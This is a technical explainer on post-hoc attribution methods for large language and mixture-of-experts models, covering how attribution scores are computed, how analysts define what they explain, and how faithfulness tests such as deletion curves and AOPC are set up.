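# Post-hoc attribution explanations for large language models and mixture-of-experts models

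## What is being explained: transformers, expert layers and attribution scores

An attribution explanation of a language model is a list of scores. Each score measures how much one part of the input or one internal component contributed to a number the model produced. The input parts are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Post-hoc methods compute these scores after the model has been trained, without changing its weights.

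People mostly want these scores when an output has gone wrong. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a summary that contains an invented fact. Someone debugging it needs to know whether the error came from the source document or from the words the model had already generated, because the two cases need different fixes. A safety researcher auditing a harmful answer wants to find the part of the prompt that triggered it. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also gives hallucinations, along with biased predictions, as the motive for its attribution method.

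### One token through a transformer

A transformer is a stack of layers that takes a sequence of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the prediction comes out at the position of the last token, "is", so that is the token to trace through the layers.

The model first looks up the token's embedding, a learned vector that is several thousand numbers long in a large model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes the layers as making a series of additions to this vector, which it calls the residual stream. Each layer adds the output of an attention block and then the output of a feedforward block, through what are called residual connections. Before each block, the model normalises a copy of the vector. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides the vector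 by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. We write x_i for the normalised vector at position i.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies x_i by three learned matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then computes

a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

output_i = (Σ_j a_ij v_j) W_O

where j runs over position i and all earlier ones, d is the length of the query, and W_O is a fourth learned matrix. Softmax exponentiates its inputs and divides by their total, so the weights a_ij are positive and add up to 1. If the query at "is" has a much larger dot product with the key at "France" than with the other keys, the value vector of "France" dominates what the head adds at "is". Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so that word order counts. Each layer runs many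 heads side by side and sums their outputs.

The feedforward block works on one position at a time. Most competitive models now use a gated form of it, as Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*:

FFN(x) = (SiLU(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up) W_down

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so one half of the block controls how much of the other half's output passes through.

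After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by an unembedding matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. The result for "Paris" is its raw score, or logit. A softmax over all the logits turns them into probabilities.

Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too. Leaving the last normalisation aside, Ferrando and colleagues write the logit as one term per attention head, one per feedforward block and one for the original embedding. A head in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer, and Jantsch and colleagues point out that the head's direct term does not include this indirect effect.

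### Expert layers

In a mixture-of-experts model, many parallel feedforward blocks, the experts, take the place of the single one. A small network, the router, scores all the experts for the token at hand, and only the k best process it. In the notation of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the layer computes

y = Σ g_i(x)·E_i(x), summed over the k selected experts

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its gate weight, the number that multiplies this output.

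The formula combines a discrete expert selection, the set of k experts included in the sum, with continuous gate weights. A tiny change in x shifts the weights slightly and usually leaves the selection unchanged. But if the change makes the scores of two experts cross so that one replaces the other, the layer's output can jump.

The open model Kimi K3 uses different formulas to select experts and to set their gate weights. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the K3 router gives each expert a sigmoid score (a number between 0 and 1), adds a correction bias specific to that expert, and selects the 16 experts with the highest sums. It then calculates the gate weights by normalising the selected experts' sigmoid scores, without the bias. Suppose a toy router must pick two of three experts with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and biases 0, 0 and 0.2. The sums are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, so the router selects the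 first and third experts. The third expert's gate weight is 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.36. Explaining that weight would not explain why the router selected the expert, because the selection also depended on the bias.

*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tests the effects of changing expert weights and expert selection in Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which selects 8 of 128 experts. When the researchers kept the eight selected experts but weighted them equally, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 34.4%. When they picked the experts at random instead, it rose by 2,436%. The study was preliminary and used its own evaluation protocol, so the exact figures deserve little emphasis, but the gap is large enough to show that the choice of experts matters far more in this model than their precise weights.

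Selection need not depend on context either. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) chooses experts in the first three expert layers by applying a predefined hash function to the token's ID number alone, so in those layers the token "is" goes to the same experts in every sentence. The later layers use learned scores.

Real expert layers also have parts that the formula omits. Kimi K3 has two shared experts that process every token. Its selected experts work on a compressed version of the vector, and the model normalises their combined output before expanding it again. Even with the selection and gate weights held fixed, the selected experts' contributions to the layer's output do not simply add up, because the normalisation divides each one by a quantity that depends on all of them.

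Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes, total parameters and active parameters, because most experts are unused for any given token. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, with 16 of 896 routed experts used per token. Each token therefore uses less than 4% of the model's parameters. According to *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameters determine the memory footprint and active parameters influence the amount of computation. Both memory and computation constrain an attribution method, since the tokens of a single prompt can together use a large share of the experts. Memory is often the tighter constraint.

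### Three ways to compute a score

Let f(x) be the target score, the single number to explain, such as the logit of "Paris". The choice of score partly determines what the explanation means. An attribution gives each token i a number φ_i. Some methods give only a size. Others, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes, also give a sign, with positive for a token that raised the prediction and negative for one that lowered it. Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents absent information, such as an all-zero embedding.

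Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again. The simplest version removes one token, or replaces its embedding with the baseline, and takes the drop in f as that token's score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, say this approach directly estimates a feature's effect. It is slow because every token needs its own run.

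Gradient methods measure how fast f changes as each input changes, and one backward pass computes this rate for every input. A forward pass runs the model from input to output. The backward pass then starts at f and works back layer by layer, using the chain rule to multiply the local rates of change. These local rates depend on the values that went through each layer in the forward pass. If a layer multiplies u by v, for instance, the rate of change with respect to u is v, so the backward pass needs the value of v. The program must therefore either store the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, or recompute them. Storing them takes up a large part of the memory that attribution uses. The basic gradient score, gradient × input, multiplies each input by the rate of change of f with respect to that input. A token's embedding has thousands of entries, so the token's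 score is the sum of these products over all the entries.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also runs backward, but it propagates a different quantity, called relevance, which starts as the value of f at the output. At each layer, a rule splits a unit's relevance among the units that fed it. The simplest rule splits it in proportion to how much each one contributed. The relevance that reaches each input is that input's score.

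All three methods give the same scores on a linear function. For example, f = 2a + 3b equals 8 at a = 1 and b = 2. With a baseline of zero, setting a to zero lowers f by 2, and setting b to zero lowers it by 6. The rates of change are 2 and 3, and multiplying them by the inputs also gives 2 and 6. Relevance propagation splits the output of 8 in proportion to the terms 2a and 3b, which again gives 2 and 6. Ancona and colleagues prove that such methods agree on linear models in general.

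Now add a threshold: f = max(0, 2a + 3b − 4). At the same inputs f = 4, and the agreement is gone.

| Method | Scores of a and b for 2a + 3b | Scores of a and b for max(0, 2a + 3b − 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | 2 and 6 | 2 and 4 |
| Gradient × input | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| Relevance propagation, proportional rule | 2 and 6 | 1 and 3 |
| Output to explain | 8 | 4 |

Removing b now lowers the output by only 4, because the function cannot fall below zero. The gradient at the input is the same as before, since the threshold does not alter the slope there. The proportional rule now distributes only 4 units. Methods within the same family can also differ. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The slope is zero for the first half of that line, so it gives 1 and 3. Under the LRP rule that Ancona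 and colleagues analyse, the constant −4 also receives a share of the relevance, so the inputs get 2 and 6, as with gradient × input.

These answers differ because each method measures a different thing, not because of an arithmetic error. The methods agree in the linear case, which hides this difference. We should expect them to disagree on transformers, which are far from linear. Attention multiplies weights computed from the input by values also computed from the input, the gated feedforward block multiplies its two halves, normalisation divides, and expert layers add a discrete choice.

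### Sums, faithfulness and plausibility

Two standard requirements for attributions concern totals. Completeness holds when the scores sum to the change in the target score between baseline and real input: Σ φ_i = f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. In the threshold example with a zero baseline, that change is 4, so scores of 1 and 3 are complete and the other two pairs in the table are not. Conservation, the matching property for relevance propagation, holds when total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the contributions in every layer then sum to the prediction logit.

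Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the product of two inputs, x₁x₂, at the point where both equal 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input one half from the baseline (0, 0), but gives the first input nothing and the second everything from the baseline (1, 0). Both results satisfy completeness; they differ because they compare the point with different baselines. Further axioms narrow the possible divisions somewhat. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a smooth enough model, any method satisfying completeness and two other common axioms, sensitivity and linearity, equals gradient × input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero when the model is linear, and for other models it is the part that can differ between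 methods.

A correct total is also no evidence that the right tokens got the credit. A method that assigned all of f(x) − f(x′) to the first word of every prompt would satisfy completeness but be useless. Users want faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model uses, as measured by a stated test. Jantsch and colleagues replace the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and record the probability of the correct next token. If the attribution is faithful, that probability should fall sharply. It should not fall much when they zero out all the other tokens instead.

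Plausibility is how well an attribution matches what a person thinks should matter, and an attribution can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a poor model might answer "Paris" whenever a prompt contains the word "capital", whatever the country. When the prompt asks for the capital of France, most readers would accept an attribution that puts the weight on "France", but a faithful attribution would put it on "capital" and reveal the fault.

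## Fixing the question before computing anything

A classifier gives an attribution method one obvious number to explain, the score of the class it picked. A language model that writes a paragraph gives it hundreds. The model predicts one token, appends that token to its input and predicts the next. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens, the probability of the response is therefore a product:

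p(y_1, …, y_T | x) = p(y_1 | x) · p(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

Every generated token except the last is both the output of its own factor and an input to all later factors. The question "Which tokens explain the output?" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves open which output is meant and whether the model's own earlier tokens count as an explanation.

### Five choices and three settings

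Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, which together form an Attribution Contract:

- the score, such as a token's logit, log-probability or probability
- the conditioning, meaning whatever stays fixed while the method varies the rest
- the target output, which can be one token, a span or the whole response
- the process by which the model generates text
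- the eligible features, the parts that can receive a score

A fixed token stays in the forward pass at its real value, but the method never varies it, so its score is exactly zero. Something can be ineligible for a score without being fixed. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the expert selection cannot receive a token score, but it changes as the input varies unless the analyst freezes it.

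The process matters because not every language model generates text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts from a masked sequence and fills in positions over many steps, so one can ask which step fixed the answer as "Paris". That question has no counterpart in ordinary next-token prediction.

Nguyen uses one translation to illustrate three settings for left-to-right models. The prompt is a request to translate "The dog is black" into French, and the model outputs "Le chien est noir".

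In the local next-token setting, the target is "noir", and both the prompt and the generated prefix "Le chien est" can receive attribution. Most of it goes to the prefix, which is reasonable because those words already make a masculine French adjective likely.

The prompt-conditioned setting has the same target but keeps the prefix fixed, so the attribution moves to "black". Its scores add up to the prompt's contribution given that prefix, which is only part of what produced "noir".

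In the span-level setting, the score is the summed log-probability of all the words in "Le chien est noir", and only words in the prompt can receive credit. "Dog" can now receive credit for "chien", and "black" for "noir".

### The self-attribution fallacy

Confusing the first two settings leads to an error that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. In the earlier example of a summary with an invented fact, suppose an analyst attributes the invented word to all the text before it, both the source document and the half-written summary. The summary's earlier words get most of the attribution and the document gets little, so the analyst concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error.

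The scores may be good, but they measure what helped predict the next word. To find out which part of the document led to the invented passage, the analyst has to keep the summary fixed up to where that passage starts, use the whole passage as the target, and assign scores only to the document.

Nguyen measured how attribution is divided among the parts of the context in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model. The model answered the first 120 validation questions of Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen then attributed the logit of each generated token to everything before it, using Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. The generated prefix received 29% of the absolute attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a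 conversation. Much of that 36% went to the marker that opens the sequence, which has no content.

So the model's own words outweighed the question even in very short answers. Dropping them from the list afterwards does not repair the explanation either, because the order of the prompt tokens depends on the setting too. Nguyen compared prompt-token rankings after changing one choice at a time:

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
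|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Prefix eligible and prefix fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical order. The third row is the odd one, since a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. The gradients show where the difference comes from. Write z_k for the logit of vocabulary entry k and a for the target token:

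∇ log p_a = ∇z_a − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

∇p_a = p_a · ∇ log p_a

The first line subtracts any effect that raises all the likely tokens alike, so log-probability and logit differ in substance. The second line only multiplies by p_a, so it doesn't change the ranking of input tokens at any single point. But Integrated Gradients averages over a path along which p_a changes, so the probability version gives more weight to points where the model assigns the target a higher probability.

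Some of the disagreement in the table could be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients leaves much of the score change on this model unaccounted for when the router reselects experts along the integration path. Nguyen does not report a comparison of rankings under one contract at different step counts, which would show how much reordering the approximation causes by itself. The figures also come from a single method and short factual answers, so while they are good evidence that these choices matter, they are weaker evidence of how much the choices matter elsewhere.

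### Why this token and not that one

A token's logit combines many decisions, such as part of speech, tense and meaning. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) separates them by explaining why a model predicted one token instead of another. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually favour the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains the "-ing" but not why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying". In the contrastive explanations, "dog" is evidence for "barking" over "crying", and "stop" is evidence for "barking" over "walking".

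The target score becomes the difference z_a − z_b, where b is the alternative, and any attribution method can then run as before. If erasing "from" lowers both logits by 3, "from" gets a contrastive score of 0. If erasing "dog" lowers the logit of "barking" by 2 and leaves the logit of "crying" unchanged, "dog" scores 2. The choice between logit and log-probability, which reordered Nguyen's rankings, no longer matters, because the softmax normaliser cancels and log p_a − log p_b equals z_a − z_b.

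Yin and Neubig tested the idea on BLiMP, a collection of nearly identical sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For 12 grammatical patterns, they wrote rules to find the word that determines the correct choice, such as "teenagers", which requires "themselves" rather than "herself". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores identified these words better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The advantage mostly grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. This tests plausibility, meaning whether the explanation matches what a linguist expects, and the model might rely on another cue. In a separate user study, contrastive explanations also helped people guess which of two words GPT-2 preferred.

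Choosing the alternative token requires a judgement about what the model should have written. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of model failures on benchmarks, describes a procedure for this. The analyst looks at the model's ten most likely tokens at the point of failure and takes the highest-ranked one that would plausibly have led to a more correct continuation. If none qualifies, the analyst checks the top ten tokens of a stronger model from the same family, and if none of those qualifies either, chooses a token by hand.

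A broader score may be more suitable when there is no particular alternative to compare against. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) uses the same gradient approach to explain a specific logit, the full predicted distribution or the model's confidence. In token-removal tests with six models and two datasets, the distribution and confidence versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

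### Answers that rest on generated reasoning

Many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the generated prefix is far longer than in Nguyen's experiment. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3 8B retrieve several facts scattered through a long text and attributed its final answer to all the preceding tokens. The reasoning received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% as it grew longer. Ranking only the input tokens did not help much. When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant input tokens were in the top tenth of the ranking, but when it reasoned first, the share fell below 10%.

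The prompt-conditioned setting fails here because once the reasoning contains "the total is 9", the answer "9" can come straight from that line, and very little depends directly on the prompt. The analyst usually wants to trace how the prompt affects the answer indirectly, through the reasoning.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace that route with a framework called CAGE. It works on top of any ordinary attribution method:

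1. Attribute each generated token to all the tokens before it, and store the scores as one row of a table.
2. Replace negative scores with zero and divide each row by its total, so that it sums to 1. The result is a matrix A, whose entry A_ij is the share of token i that comes directly from token j. Prompt tokens have rows of zeros.
3. Add up the influence along every path through the generated tokens: Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in time.
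4. Add the rows of Y for the answer's tokens and read off the columns for the prompt.

Suppose a prompt contains "Ann has 3 apples" (A) and "Ben has twice as many" (B), and the model writes "Ben has 6" before answering "9 in total". Suppose also that the middle step depends equally on A and B, while the answer's attribution weights are 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for the middle step. If we count only direct influence, A gets three times as much credit as B. CAGE also counts their influence through the middle step, so A gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 and B gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

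Walker and Ewetz ran CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, scoring sentences rather than tokens. The tasks were arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, multi-step questions, and a fact-listing exercise. For the deletion tests, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and recorded how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE improved on direct attribution in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% on the question and fact tasks and 16% on arithmetic.

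The average gains of up to 40% reported in the abstract come from a different measure, which counts a needed arithmetic sentence as covered if its share of the attribution is within half of an equal share. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons on this measure. But a model may not use the needed sentences equally, so the deletion results are better evidence.

CAGE's arithmetic relies on some strong assumptions. It discards evidence that counted against a step, and it treats influence as multiplying along a path, which Walker and Ewetz present as an abstraction and not as the model's real computation. They also tested relaxing the rules on 100 multi-step questions with Qwen 3 8B. Removing the division in step 2 raised the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, from 0.186 to 0.212 with perturbation scores as the base method, but lowered it slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, with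 scores that combine attention and gradients. So the division does not always improve the result, although the paper reports that relaxing it consistently hurts. Without the division, however, values can grow very large along long paths and dominate the rest of the explanation.

### Later methods for long responses

The more practical objection to CAGE is that it needs one attribution run for every generated step. Pan and colleagues avoid this in their own method, FlashTrace, by treating a whole span as one target. FlashTrace first sums each source token's attention weights over the span, so it processes the token's value vector only once. It then attributes the answer and uses the scores on the reasoning as weights for a second pass. Finally, it adds the two passes' scores for the input, discounting the second by the share of attribution that went to the reasoning. For a 5,000-token span,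 this took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest comparison method. The main results do not include CAGE.

Two passes follow only some of the paths. Pan and colleagues found that an exhaustive version of FlashTrace, which traces every reasoning token, scored about 10% better on the deletion test but took roughly 15 times as long to run. The loss may be larger when evidence reaches the answer through many weak paths. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image question whose answer depended on an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the strongest path ranked it 51st, and summing all paths ranked it second. This sum is algebraically the same as the one in CAGE, except that it uses a different normalisation and adds a factor that weights paths by length.

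*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the full response, including its reasoning, instead of tracing paths through the reasoning to the answer. It keeps the response text fixed and compares its log-probability under the original prompt with its log-probability under a version in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the eligible tokens. It then splits the difference into signed contributions that sum to it exactly. A prompt token that shaped a reasoning step gets credit for that step directly.

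On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion scores on 10 of 13 tasks, and FlashTrace was better on the three that asked for several keys at once. The test suits DeltaTrace because it masks tokens the same way DeltaTrace does and rescores the full response, which is also what DeltaTrace explains. Explaining the full response means counting every reasoning step, including a detour that had no bearing on the answer, whereas CAGE and FlashTrace start from the answer and weight the steps by their importance to it.

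When the analyst wants to explain the reasoning itself, generated text should be eligible for attribution. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) splits reasoning at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and uses Integrated Gradients to score each segment's contribution to the final answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) score each step's effect on every later step. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one unit of the prompt or response at a time, runs the model once after each removal, and measures the change in log-probability of each unit that follows. It then fits a linear model to these changes, though with single removals the fitted weights are essentially the measured drops.

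AttriCoT's rankings beat those of its closest competitor in 19 of 20 cases across five datasets and four models. Reliance on the prompt was typically high at the start of a response, fell, and rose again past the middle. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models are checking an answer against the question at that point, but have not yet confirmed this.

In conversations with AI agents, the steps to trace are whole turns. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies attribution recursively from turn to turn because a single pass tends to stop too early. Two steps back from the target, single-pass attribution gave any score to fewer than 20% of the true source turns. With recursion, the share stayed above 50% at every depth. For two of the underlying attribution methods, recursion raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for recovered links between turns by 23 to 44 percentage points.

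All these methods estimate how a prompt token influenced the particular reasoning in an existing transcript. Removing the token and letting the model write a new response would address a different question, and the new reasoning might reach the same answer by another route. Wei and colleagues keep the text fixed partly because resampling takes much more computation.

### What to write down

Nguyen's contract does not determine which question to ask, since that depends on the purpose. It does give the analyst most of a list to fill in before running anything. The baseline belongs on the list too, since the scores depend on it. For the invented fact in the summary, say a wrong name, the entries might look like this:

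| Choice | What to record | Entry for the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Target output | The exact tokens | The wrong name, and nothing after it |
| Score | The number, and any alternative it is measured against | Log-probability of the wrong name minus that of the correct one |
| Fixed parts | Generated text, and expert selection if the model has experts | The summary up to the name, and the expert selection from the original run |
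| Process | Order of generation, and whether influence passes through generated steps | Left to right, direct influence only |
| Eligible features | What can receive a score, and in what units | Sentences of the source document |
| Baseline | What stands for absent information | End-of-sequence tokens in place of the document |

An analyst who suspects that earlier sentences of the summary caused the model's error would swap two of these entries, making those sentences eligible for attribution and holding the document fixed.

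## Choosing a faithfulness test

A completed contract also determines much of the test used to check the attribution. Nguyen's rule is that the test should change only the features that could receive an attribution score and measure the same target score that the method explained. For the wrong name in the summary, the analyst would remove sentences from the source document in order of attribution and recompute the wrong name's score relative to the correct one's.

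A deletion test requires choosing how to remove a sentence and how to combine the resulting numbers into one score. Papers differ on both, so a faithful explanation should have a high "deletion score" in some papers and a low one in others.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes tokens in steps and records the target score after each step. Most-relevant-first (MoRF) order starts with the highest-scored token, and the target score should fall quickly if the attribution is faithful. Least-relevant-first (LeRF) order starts with the lowest-scored token, and the target score should then stay high until the last few tokens are removed.

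Take a prompt of four tokens, A, B, C and D, ranked in that order by an attribution method. The logit of the answer might run as follows:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Least relevant first | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 |

The mean of each row represents the area under its curve. The area between the curves is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3.0, and a larger area indicates a more faithful explanation. Achtibat and colleagues use this score for their faithfulness results.

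Both curves start at the full prompt and end at the empty one, so their endpoints cancel in the difference and only the order of removal affects the score. If removing any token made a model's output collapse, every ranking would get a low MoRF mean, which looks good, but the LeRF mean would also be low and the difference would stay small. A random ranking should score about zero, since its reverse is just as random. With LLaMa 2-7b, random rankings scored −0.01 on film reviews and −0.07 on Wikipedia text, both within one standard error of zero. A clearly negative score means the ranking is worse than chance. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers in sequence, scored −3.49 on the Wikipedia text.

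An insertion test starts from the empty prompt and puts tokens back, usually the most relevant first, so the target score should rise quickly. In the example, the score would run 0, 5, 7, 7.5, 8, which is the LeRF row in reverse. Insertion in this order and LeRF deletion give the model the same inputs, so insertion adds nothing to a study that reports both deletion orders. This holds only if the "empty" prompt and the removed tokens use the same replacement. Sarpong and Commey note that the curves depend on both choices.

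### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Many language papers use a pair of measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x \ r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Here p is the probability of the model's original prediction, x is the full input, r is the set of tokens that the explanation selects, and x \ r is the input without them. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected tokens should lower p. It should also have low sufficiency, because p should be nearly as high with the selected tokens alone as with the full input. Despite the metric's name, a larger sufficiency value means that the tokens were less sufficient.

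An attribution ranks tokens but does not select any, so the analyst needs a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues avoid relying on a single one by averaging over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and call the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · Σ_k [p(x) − p(x \ r_k)], summed over k = 0, …, K

where r_k is the selection at cut-off k and r_0 is empty. The version for sufficiency replaces x \ r_k with r_k.

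These measures are closely related to the two deletion curves. In the example, using the logit instead of the probability and every possible number of tokens as a cut-off, the drops for comprehensiveness are 0, 5, 7, 7.5 and 8, with a mean of 5.5. For sufficiency they are 8, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 2.5. The difference between the means is again 3.0. It always equals the area between the curves, because average comprehensiveness is f(x) minus the MoRF mean and average sufficiency is f(x) minus the LeRF mean. With ERASER's five cut-offs, the two are no longer exactly equal, because four of the cut-offs lie in the top fifth of the ranking and the result depends mostly on the tokens there.

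Small differences in definition change the numbers. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, leave out the step at which nothing has gone yet, which would raise comprehensiveness in the example from 5.5 to 6.875. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens. Other studies change what they count. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) records whether the prediction changed, and so do Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, who remove 5% of the tokens at a time. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how much support remains for the original answer. The direction of a good result changes with these choices:

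| Study | What it records | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | Mean logit, LeRF minus MoRF | High |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Fall in probability | Comprehensiveness high, sufficiency low |
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | Predictions changed by removal, predictions kept by the top tokens alone | Both high |
| Huang and Chan | Share of predictions that changed | Deletion high, insertion low |
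| *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* | Support left for the original answer | Comprehensiveness low, sufficiency high |

Counting changed predictions is easy to understand and suits classifiers, but it misses any loss of confidence too small to change the prediction. If an attribution explains a logit or log-probability, measuring the change in that same score tests the attribution more directly.

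AOPC values from different models are not comparable, even when the attributions are perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four features, both with an output of 1. The first has weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The correct ranking gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, because the second relies on fewer features. On real classifiers, the best achievable value averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each value between the worst and best values that any removal order could give on that input. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every order, so for longer texts they use a beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step.

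### Leave-one-out as a reference

The simplest perturbation method removes each token on its own to give it a leave-one-out (LOO) score. The ranking of all tokens by LOO score can then serve as a reference, and the test measures how well the attribution's ranking correlates with it. Unlike AOPC with a few cut-offs, this test checks every position in the ranking. In the four-token example, the first steps of the two curves already give LOO scores of 5 for A and 0.5 for D, but B and C each need another run.

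Value Zeroing, which runs the model many times to measure the effect of zeroing token representations, took 45 seconds per film review in Huang and Chan's timings for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.63 seconds for gradient × input.

LOO is also a poor reference when several tokens supply the same evidence. One of Edin and colleagues' toy models computes 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄), which equals 1 when all four features are present. Removing any single feature changes nothing, so every LOO score is zero, but removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 0.7. A prompt that states the same fact twice behaves similarly. With "and" in place of "or", the LOO scores are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to twice the output. An attribution can therefore be correct and still correlate poorly with LOO, because it handles shared evidence differently.

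### What takes the place of a removed token

Achtibat and colleagues remove a token by setting its whole embedding to zero. The other tokens keep their positions, and because the zero vector is also the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients, the test and the attribution can represent a missing token in the same way. But later tokens still attend to the zeroed position. In a model without bias terms, a zero embedding gives a zero key in the first layer and therefore an attention score of 0, which softmax still turns into a positive weight. Attention also moves information from earlier tokens into that position, and later tokens can then receive it from there.

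A mask token is the natural choice for a model such as BERT, which was trained to treat it as a missing word. Edin and colleagues use it where they can. GPT-2 has no mask or padding token, so for that model they use the end-of-sequence token, as the CAGE and DeltaTrace tests do for newer models. This token appears in the model's training data, but it marks the end of a text. Deleting the input token instead of replacing it leaves only original text but shifts the position of everything after it.

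Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing one replacement. Their score for prompt token i is

A_i = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The denominator averages the probability of the response over every possible token at position i, weighted by the model's probability for that token given the rest of the prompt. This defines "absent" clearly and keeps the prompt at its full length, but computing the exact average takes a lot of computation because it covers the whole vocabulary.

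Any of the simpler replacements can produce an input unlike the training text, and that alone may lower the target score. A sensible default is to run the test once with the replacement that matches the attribution's baseline and once with a different replacement. If the ranking of two methods reverses between the runs, the test has not shown which is more faithful.

### Tokens or phrases

Removing single tokens gives the finest detail, but the model may predict a name from its remaining tokens. Removing whole phrases or sentences avoids this and takes fewer runs. However, a method that selects long phrases removes more text at each step, so the comparison has to account for length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore gives every method the same number of distinct tokens to remove.

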